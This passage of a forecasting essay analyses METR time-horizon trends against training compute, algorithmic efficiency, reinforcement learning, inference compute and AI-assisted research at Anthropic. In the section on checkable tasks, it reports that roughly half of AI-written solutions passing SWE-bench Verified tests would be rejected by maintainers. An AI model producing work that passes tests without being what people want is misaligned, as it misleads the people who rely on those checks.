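But the exponent is too low. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving the error rate this way takes about 90 times as much training compute under Chinchilla scaling, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.15. Tenfold compute would then lengthen the horizon only 1.4-fold, half the 2.8-fold gain from the Llama and Qwen families. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of them don't affect whether a task succeeds. The errors that ruin tasks may well fall faster than that average, which would explain the difference but would also mean that γ has to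 be measured.

### Errors that depend on each other

If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, success would decline exponentially with task length, as METR notes, rather than follow the logistic curve METR fits. The 80% horizon would then be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter, so success falls more gradually than an exponential decline would predict.

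Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fits METR's data well. In 2026 he and Fergus Hamilton both concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the horizon curve can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard ones flattens the curve even if the risk within each task is constant.

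Zhao gets more information from repeated runs. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. The curve for two successes should then lie one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for a single success. A smaller shift means that the risk rises during a task.

On TH1.1, the median shift across models was 0.66 doublings. For the five best models on METR's original suite, Zhao's 95% intervals lay entirely below one doubling, even when he compared only runs from different batches. The finding is fragile, because on TH1.1 no leading model's interval lay entirely below one doubling when he used only tasks that METR had timed people on. A small shift could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need, which would be a property of the tasks rather than of how errors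 build up.

A rising risk would change the exponent, but the relationship would still be a power law. Suppose the total risk of failure grows as the power k of task length, and extra compute reduces it by the same factor on every task. The horizon is then proportional to the error level raised to the power −1/k, where 1/k is Zhao's shift. With a shift of 0.66, tenfold compute would have to cut the error level to about 20% of its previous value, instead of 35%, to lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. This makes the gap between the loss-based prediction and the measured γ even larger.

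Failures also cluster in particular tasks. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. Many failures therefore reflect something the model can't do, and random slips cause fewer of them than the formula implies. One can still use the formula by treating ε as the share of steps that are beyond the model, but it then describes an average over tasks rather than any single task.

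Within a task, one error can lead to more. Sinha and colleagues tested this by inserting made-up histories with a chosen share of wrong answers into the model's context and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue one full of mistakes with more mistakes.

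Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when all their previous answers were wrong. Reasoning also let models handle far more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. A change of method can alter how errors accumulate at a given model size, which is another reason to doubt that a slope from older model families holds for reasoning models.

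The formula also assumes that any error makes the agent fail the task, but a coding agent can run its program, see it fail and fix it. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs 90% of its errors, its horizon is about 690 steps instead of 69. γ is unaffected if the repair rate is 90% at every model size. If tenfold compute also raised the repair rate to 95%, the horizon would grow 5.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. Models can't test their answers to GPQA questions the way agents can test their code in METR's tasks, so a γ imputed from question-and-answer benchmarks is too low for agents if larger models are better at repairing their errors.

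## Comparing the ratio before and after 2024

In the Llama and Qwen families, the time horizon doubled about 1.5 times per tenfold increase in effective compute. If the horizon follows a single power law, frontier trends should give about the same number in every period.

The table shows three of those trends divided by the growth of effective compute, assuming training compute grows 5x a year throughout. It covers three annual growth rates for algorithmic efficiency: 3x (close to the loss-based estimate), 6x (the benchmark-based estimate) and 60x (roughly the highest catch-up estimate).

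| Horizon trend | Doublings a year | Doublings per tenfold, efficiency at 3x | At 6x | At 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 1.76 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 2.79 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 4.12 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The ratio rises by the same factor in every column from the first row to the last (207 ÷ 88.6 ≈ 2.3), because the denominator cancels. Algorithmic progress much faster than 3x a year would therefore help explain this rise only if efficiency growth itself increased after 2024.

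A high estimate of efficiency growth for the whole period makes a constant ratio harder to defend. For the ratio to stay constant, effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, would have to grow 2.3 times as fast as before, while training compute grew no faster. Efficiency would now have to grow about 110x a year if it used to grow 3x a year, or about 570x if it used to grow 6x.

### Did the trend really break?

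Part of the factor of 2.3 comes from comparing two different task suites. The next table compares METR's doubling times within each suite instead. Its last two columns show how much the ratio rose, assuming the inputs grew at a steady rate.

| Suite | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | Rise in ratio, since 2023 | Rise in ratio, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 195.8 days (162–223) | 165.3 days (129–211) | 108.9 days | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
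| TH1.1 | 196.5 days | 130.8 days (107–161) | 88.6 days | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

On the original suite, the intervals for the first two periods overlap so much that growth may not have changed. The evidence for a change is stronger on TH1.1, where METR also found that the line since 2019 fits slightly less well.

The long-run trends include some models from after 2023, which could hide part of the change, but the effect is small. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds. GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes on the original suite, which gives a doubling time of 203 days between the two models, or 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, which gives 222 days.

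Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the change either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, only about half a doubling. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people did METR's harder tasks. If they did, the rated lengths of long tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than it seems.

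Fitting a line from a chosen start date can't show on its own that a trend broke. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a better test, which compares how well different curves predict data left out of the fit. It uses four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

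Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), a line that could bend once, and five curves that got steeper over time at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The researchers first fitted the curves to time-horizon data up to January 2024 and used them to predict the later data. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. They also tried four ways of selecting models and checked whether dropping some of the data changed which curve ranked first.

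The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures, including METR's horizon. Reasoning models jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. If the ratio had stayed constant and inputs had grown steadily, the result would have been a single straight line. At least one of those two assumptions therefore fails after 2023, but this test can't be used to determine which.

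WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. If effective compute had started growing faster for every kind of task, progress should have sped up there too. But models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

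The jump affects the ratio because a line fitted across it is too steep. METR's figures roughly illustrate this. On the new tasks, METR measured a horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that December. The horizon therefore doubled three times in seven months, or about once every 70 days. The next three doublings, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, took almost a year, or about four months each.

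Three models are too few for a precise rate, and the scale may have exaggerated the rapid growth in 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that, because of the kink between 2 and 30 minutes, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth from GPT-4o to o1 falls in the easier range.

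A four-month doubling time probably describes the later period better than 88.6 days. With effective compute growing 15x a year, it gives 2.6 doublings of the time horizon per tenfold increase in compute, 1.7 times the long-run ratio. Several of the curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on individual measures, and if one of them is right, the ratio may still be rising.

### The ratio with more recent inputs

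The table at the start of the section holds training compute growth at 5x a year. That rate is reasonable for the long run but too fast for the best agents since GPT-4. Their training compute grew less than 1.7x a year up to o3 and perhaps 2x to 4x a year up to GPT-6 Astra.

The next table uses 2.5x for the recent period, with a range of 1.6x to 4x. For long-run efficiency, it uses 3x, with the range from the loss-based estimate. For efficiency since 2023, it uses 6x, with the wider range from Epoch AI's review of the evidence. The ranges for the ratio treat the errors in the three inputs as independent. They are rough because the published intervals don't all have the same confidence level.

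| | 2019 to early 2025 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon | 207 days (166–240) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Growth of training compute a year | 5x (4–6) | 2.5x (1.6–4) |
| Growth of efficiency a year | 3x (1.8–6.3) | 6x (2–50) |
| Growth of effective compute a year | 15x | 15x |
| Doublings per tenfold | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) | 2.4 (1.3–4.4) |
| Horizon gain per tenfold | 2.8x | 5.2x |

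Effective compute grows 15x a year in both columns because slower growth in training compute offsets faster growth in efficiency. The ratio rises 1.6-fold, as it would have if neither of those growth rates had changed.

The two ranges overlap from 1.3 to 2.1, so these data don't rule out a constant ratio of about 1.5. Most of the second range's width comes from uncertainty about efficiency growth. If efficiency were known to have grown exactly 6x a year since 2023, the range would narrow to between 1.8 and 3.1, which excludes 1.5.

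### How much efficiency a constant ratio would need

Whitfill and colleagues derived efficiency growth from the long-run trend. If γ stays at their value of 0.454, the same calculation works for the faster trends. On the 88.6-day trend, the horizon grows 1.24 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute must grow 1.24 ÷ 0.454 = 2.73 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute, which grows 5x a year, accounts for 0.70 of that, so efficiency must account for the other 2.03, or about 110x a year.

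| Doubling time | Efficiency growth needed, compute at 5x a year | Compute at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3x | 6x |
| 130.8 days | 14x | 28x |
| Four months | 20x | 39x |
| 88.6 days | 110x | 220x |

The long-run trend requires about the rate the loss-based method found. The 130.8-day trend requires 14x, with a range of 6x to 37x across the trend's interval. That is above the best guesses of 6x and 10x for the frontier but well within their ranges, and it is close to MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16x. The four-month trend requires a little more than 14x. Newsroom America also reports a four-month doubling time on METR's plot.

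The 88.6-day trend is much harder to explain this way. Even MIRI's highest average for catch-up, 57x a year, is only about half the required rate, and the frontier advances more slowly than others catch up. The last column is more relevant for the best agents, and every requirement there is twice as high.

The result is very sensitive to γ. If γ is 0.62, the value from the average slope of the Llama generations, efficiency would have to grow only 20x a year to explain the recent 88.6-day trend. But it would have to grow just 1.4x a year to explain the earlier 207-day trend, which is lower than almost every published estimate. No single γ makes both trends easy to explain, because efficiency growth has to rise sharply between them for any γ. A higher γ mainly makes the recent trend easier to explain and the earlier one harder.

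### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Comparing the first GPT-4 with GPT-5 seems to support a constant ratio. On TH1.1, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 61, or 5.9 doublings. One contributor to the AI Futures Model has estimated that GPT-5 used 10,000x more effective compute, or four tenfold increases. That gives about 1.5 doublings per tenfold increase, almost exactly the slope from the model families.

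The numerator, 5.9 doublings, is fairly uncertain. On the original suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes, which is only 4.7 doublings and would make the ratio 1.2. METR ran the first GPT-4 on its older software because OpenAI was about to withdraw the model. On the original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with that software and 6.0 minutes with the newer software, so GPT-4's 3.5 minutes may be slightly too long. About three of the 5.9 doublings are below 30 minutes, where the horizon rises easily.

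The bigger problem is that the denominator, four orders of magnitude, is an output of the AI Futures Model, not a measurement of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 and GPT-5. If GPT-5 took a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, as Epoch AI's comparison suggests, it used about five times as much as GPT-4, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Better methods would have had to supply the other 3.3 orders of magnitude in the 29 months between the two releases, which means efficiency growing about 24x a year.

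If efficiency grew 3x to 10x a year, the gap in effective compute would be only 1.8 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The ratio would then be 1.9 to 3.2 doublings per tenfold increase in effective compute, which would no longer agree with the model families.

The figure of four orders is probably not independent of measured capability either. The same author treats effective compute, scores on a capability index and "years of recent progress" as interchangeable ways to describe the gap. One can in fact get close to four orders from benchmark scores alone. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 on their capability scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of 1.05. Dividing the gap by the slope within a model family converts it to effective compute:

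| Slope used | Score gained per tenfold compute | GPT-4 to GPT-5, in orders of magnitude | Doublings per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three Llama generations | 0.39 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 0.27 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The second row comes close to the 10,000x figure without using any information about how OpenAI trained GPT-5. But a ratio calculated this way can't test whether the horizon responds to GPT-5's inputs as it did to those of earlier models, because it combines the slope of the Llama models with the fact that horizons rise with benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues' conversion from score to horizon predicts 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, so the gap in horizons adds little information beyond the gap in scores.

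The example is therefore consistent with a constant ratio but provides very little evidence for one. Testing whether the ratio is constant would require knowing GPT-5's training compute and measuring how much compute GPT-4's methods would have needed to match GPT-5 on long software tasks.

### Why a constant ratio is hard to refute

Nobody outside the companies can directly observe two quantities in the growth equation, γ and the growth of efficiency. For any horizon trend and any γ, some rate of efficiency growth satisfies the equation, so someone who believes the ratio is constant can always attribute faster horizon growth to unmeasured improvements in algorithms or data.

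For example, these two descriptions fit the 88.6-day trend equally well, with training compute growing 5x a year in both:

| | γ | Efficiency growth a year | Horizon growth a year if training compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio, much faster algorithms | 0.454 | 110x | 8x |
| Higher ratio, steady algorithms | 1.05 | 3x | 3x |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate. The two descriptions match for the past but differ in how much the horizon depends on larger training runs, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

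A theory becomes testable when it limits how fast efficiency can grow. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency can grow only *k* times as fast as experimental compute. Their argument for a constant γ also fails if horizon growth sped up while research compute growth did not.

With their values for γ and *k*, the 130.8-day trend would require research compute to grow about 9x a year, and the 88.6-day trend about 25x. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and the part used for research grew more slowly in the second year. A fairer test is to use only OpenAI's models, whose horizon doubled every 149 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That would require research compute to grow about 7x a year.

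Adding researchers to the model doesn't close the gap, because OpenAI's staff grew 1.6x a year, more slowly than its compute. So either at least one of the model's values is too low for this period, or algorithms improved for reasons other than more experiments. But the gap for OpenAI alone is modest, and an error of a few doublings in GPT-4's or GPT-5's horizon would remove it.

Independent estimates of efficiency could settle whether the ratio changed if they covered both periods with one method. The loss-based estimate stops in 2023, and MIRI's catch-up estimate starts there. Much of the difference between their results, 3x and 16x, comes from what the two methods measure, so comparing them would overstate any acceleration. Testing reasoning models of several sizes, all trained with the same methods, would also help. A slope near 1 would mean the ratio had changed, while a slope near 0.45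 would point to faster efficiency growth.

Anthropic has some of the missing data. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

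If the horizon keeps rising in step with that index, a constant ratio would mean that effective compute also grew 1.9 times as fast. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15x a year, with 5x from training compute and 3x from efficiency. If training compute kept growing 5x a year, efficiency growth would have had to rise from 3x to about 34x a year, or to between 12x and 390x across METR's interval. METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, which could explain faster efficiency growth.

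The frontier as a whole may have sped up less. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with other developers. METR's estimate also includes unreleased models, which don't appear in the horizon trend.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it could use, which included Anthropic's training compute and its historical measurements of algorithmic efficiency, for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The efficiency measurements could show whether efficiency grew fast enough to keep the ratio constant, at least at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the public findings give the acceleration without the efficiency figures needed to interpret it.

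## Explaining growth that the measured inputs do not cover

Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about one more time per year than 15x annual growth in effective compute can explain if γ is 0.454. On the faster trend since 2024, the unexplained growth is more than two doublings per year.

One possible source of these doublings is *inference compute*, the compute a trained model uses while it works on a task. Adding it to the formula gives

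growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency) + δ × growth of inference compute

where δ (delta) does for inference compute what γ does for effective compute. If one of the three inputs grew faster than people thought, γ can stay the same, even though a ratio calculated without the extra growth would rise. If γ itself rose, every future training run would lengthen the horizon more than past runs did. Most of the candidate explanations are about inputs.

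### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Models trained this way learn to check their work and to try something else when an approach fails, habits that help more on long tasks than on short ones.

Post-training started at only about 1% of pretraining compute, so RL compute could grow many times over while total training compute hardly changed. The table illustrates this by holding pretraining at 100 units of compute and assuming that the horizon doubles with every tenfold increase in RL compute.

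| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth of the total | Horizon growth ÷ growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 10 | 101 → 110 | 1.09x | 8.1 |
| 10 → 100 | 110 → 200 | 1.8x | 1.2 |
| 100 → 1,000 | 200 → 1,100 | 5.5x | 0.4 |
| 1,000 → 10,000 | 1,100 → 10,100 | 9.2x | 0.3 |

The horizon responds to RL the same way in every row, but its ratio to total compute falls from 8.1 to 0.3. Someone with data from only the first two rows would conclude that training compute had become far more productive.

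It is uncertain how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show scores on a mathematics competition rising with RL compute and with inference compute, both on log scales. Scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute, so 10,000 times as much RL compute improves the score about as much as 100 times as much inference compute. Ord combined this with older estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times as much training compute. Together, these estimates imply that matching the gain from one full GPT generation, which is about 100 times as much training compute, would take about a million times as much RL compute.

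These exchange rates imply that if the elasticity γ is 0.454 for ordinary training compute, it is two-thirds of that (0.30) for inference compute and one-third (0.15) for RL compute. Tenfold RL compute would then lengthen the horizon only 1.4-fold. Raising RL compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute would double the horizon, enough to explain one year of the excess growth since 2023.

Ord's numbers probably understate the effect on agents. They come from one company's results on short mathematics problems, and they describe giving more RL to a model that has already learned to reason. Moving from a model that answers directly to one that reasons probably helped much more. Epoch AI estimates that this step gave early reasoning models a gain equivalent to about ten times as much training compute. With γ at 0.454, a one-off tenfold gain adds 1.5 doublings of time horizon.

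This gain counts as algorithmic efficiency in the formula, so γ doesn't need to change. However, nobody has published a measurement of γ on a family of reasoning models.

RL compute can't keep growing tenfold with little effect on total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. RL also becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information regardless of the attempt's length, so the model learns no more from an attempt that takes a hundred times as much compute than from a short one. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring intermediate steps, if they can tell which steps were good.

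*METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to forecast that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. One of the trends plotted in the post returns to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026.

So far the data don't show this. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from then on, the best model of September 2026 would have had a horizon of about 13 hours, or about 34 hours if it had doubled every three and a half months. The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 40 hours (a work week), which fits the faster rate.

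The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different task suites and the 320-minute estimate has an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from the top of that interval, even doubling every seven months would have reached about 30 hours. Results on OpenAI's internal research tasks are also more consistent with a slowdown, particularly at 80% success. But a return to the old pace in 2026 now looks unlikely, and the forecast will have to rely on 2027.

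Continued fast growth wouldn't prove that RL still takes little compute. If Astra really was OpenAI's largest training run, total compute has started to grow again for the best agents, which lets developers spend more of it on RL. Other causes may also have replaced RL as the source of growth.

### Inference compute

A model that reasons at length before it answers can explore more approaches and catch more of its own mistakes. The longer reasoning doesn't change its training compute, so all of the improvement looks like growth that the measured inputs don't cover.

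Ord thinks most of the recent gains come from models writing longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he divides a reasoning model's improvement into how much better it does when its answers are about as long as an ordinary model's, and what it gains by writing more. On the benchmarks he examined, writing more contributed most of the improvement. Unlike better training, which a developer pays for once, longer answers add to the cost of every run.

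With δ at 0.30, inference compute per task would have to grow about 10x a year to explain the whole excess since 2023, which is plausible for the years when developers switched to reasoning models. To explain the excess since 2024, it would have to grow more than 200x a year, which is implausible over any length of time.

Some of the growth in inference compute is also an effect of longer horizons. An agent that can work through a task ten times as long will write more commands and read more output, even if it does no more reasoning per step. Treating all of that extra compute as a cause of longer horizons would exaggerate its importance.

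METR's evaluation of GPT-5 provides the best evidence against Ord's view. METR plotted each model's horizon against the number of tokens it could use. GPT-4o's horizon levels off near ten minutes, while GPT-5's keeps rising past two hours. If inference compute were the main cause of the growth in horizon, GPT-4o should have come much closer to GPT-5 with the same token budget.

Ord and METR can both be right about their data, because training and inference compute depend on each other. These invented horizons show how:

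| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Newer model | 15 minutes | 130 minutes |

The horizon doubles four times between the older model with a small budget and the newer model with a large one, but how much of that growth is credited to training and how much to inference compute depends on which change comes first. If the budget increases first, inference compute gets credit for 0.3 doublings and training for 3.7. If the model is replaced first, training gets 0.9 and inference compute gets 3.1. METR's curves resemble the first order, and Ord's method resembles the second.

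The example also shows why a single δ is inadequate, since δ is close to zero for GPT-4o above a modest budget and much larger for GPT-5. Reasoning training seems to matter largely because it makes a big token budget useful. Attributing the growth to inference compute alone therefore leaves out the training that made the extra compute useful.

Trends over time can't separate the two because reasoning models brought more RL, more inference compute and longer reasoning all at once, as Epoch AI points out. METR's token curves are more informative because they vary the token budget while keeping the model fixed. With curves like these for every model in the trend, researchers could calculate γ at a constant budget. It would be lower than the ratio calculated from the published horizons, by an amount that depends on how much the budgets have grown.

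Cost limits how long inference compute can keep growing faster than everything else. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 data, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have charged for the same task, so agents could become several times more expensive and still be worth using. If inference compute grew 10x a year, that margin would last about a year, unless prices fell. After that, inference compute per hour of human work could grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper.

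### Training aimed at checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's software tasks. Because developers want to sell coding agents, they also have good reasons to buy or create many automatically scored programming tasks. Training on these tasks could lengthen the measured horizon more than it improves the model at other work.

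Such data takes money and specialists' time but almost no extra training compute, so in the formula it counts as algorithmic efficiency on software tasks.

Targeted training would have to be very effective to explain the whole excess. With training compute growing 2.5x a year, a constant γ requires efficiency on METR's tasks to have grown 28x a year since 2023. If general efficiency grew 6x a year, targeted training would have to supply another factor of 4.7 every year. No direct measurement of its effect exists, since developers don't publish what they spend on targeted training data or how much it helps.

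The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 is indirect evidence that developers' choices matter. But METR compared domains and found that time horizons grew about as fast for operating a computer through its screen as for programming. This counts against an explanation based on programming alone, though developers also train models for computer use.

Scores from automatic tests also overstate how useful an agent's work is. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 result that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If an agent passes the tests on 70% of problems and maintainers would accept half of those solutions, its success rate falls to 35%. On METR's curve with β at 0.6, that drop corresponds to a horizon about five times shorter.

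This gap would affect γ only if it were widening, which would happen if models improved faster at passing tests than at writing code that people want to keep. The slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

Targeted training gets harder as horizons lengthen, because someone has to design tasks that take people weeks, write a reliable way to score them and confirm that they can be done. But AI systems can help to write tasks, and much of what a model learns from short tasks carries over to longer ones, so this source of growth has no obvious end date. Still, a forecast for work that is hard to check should use a lower γ than the one estimated from software horizons.

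### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

AI systems now help improve AI systems by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. This can make algorithmic efficiency grow faster without any increase in training compute.

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects their judgement of all the evidence and is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index.

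Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with a lot of uncertainty, about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate of Anthropic's index, the index would have grown at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The 80% estimate is for October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

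METR reached this attribution partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute. Employees' accounts are consistent with AI as the cause, but METR considers their numbers very weak evidence. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Respondents answered quickly, and individual productivity does not measure how fast the whole company works.

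METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Without the newest of them, the acceleration was only 1.7x, according to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth.

Before METR's study, Benjamin Todd was cautious for a similar reason. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he noted that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's finding on compute directly addresses that worry, but readers can't check it because the supporting data are not public.

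### Redactions and criticism

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

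In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got a verdict without the evidence for it. He also compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and then described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

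According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

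METR lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less. Growth at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR may instead have underestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further, or to cases where the index understated real-world effects.

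### Why the study can't explain the faster trend since 2024

Doubling the growth rate of Anthropic's index need not double that of the time horizon, because the index is not a time horizon. The public trend allows a rough check. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and its growth then sped up 1.9-fold, it would double about every two months. At that rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the best model of September 2026 would have had a horizon of about three work weeks, but the reported figure is about one work week.

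The gap means that the doubling METR found at Anthropic has not clearly appeared in the time horizons of public models. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model and much of the acceleration at Anthropic was in models it hadn't released.

METR compared the year after October 2025 with a baseline that began in March 2024. That baseline covers most of the period in which the horizon was already doubling every 89 to 131 days, so a speed-up relative to it can't explain why the horizon grew faster in the baseline years than from 2019 to 2023.

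AI assistance was probably too weak to have had much effect in 2024. The best agents' horizon rose from about 5 minutes to about 40 minutes that year, so they could help with short pieces of code but not with most research. Reasoning models, trained with RL and given more inference compute, better explain the first acceleration. AI-assisted research is a serious candidate for explaining growth only from late 2025.

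### From faster staff to a longer horizon

Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by less than the productivity gain, because research also needs compute for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff did everything four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. According to the essay, a fourfold speed-up of staff was very unlikely with the AI systems Anthropic had at the time.

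In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa is more optimistic about staff productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. For example, if research output grew as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double research output.

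He lists ways the argument could fail. AI-written code may be more than twice as long for the same function, much of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, or researchers may be producing it because they enjoy doing so. He guesses that overall progress would double in speed when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive.

To compare the two estimates, suppose the speed of progress is proportional to some power of staff productivity. Redwood Research's numbers imply a power of 0.40, and Kwa's imply 0.55.

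| Staff productivity | Speed of progress at 0.40 | Speed of progress at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| 3.5x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 5x | 1.9x | 2.4x |
| 12x | 2.7x | 4.0x |

If AI alone caused a 1.9-fold acceleration, staff would have to be 3 to 5 times as productive. If the 12x from the polls were accurate, progress should have sped up 2.7 to 4 times, which is mostly above METR's interval for the index. Either staff overestimate their gains or something else limits the company's progress more than these estimates assume. The two sources also define productivity somewhat differently, so the table gives only rough sizes.

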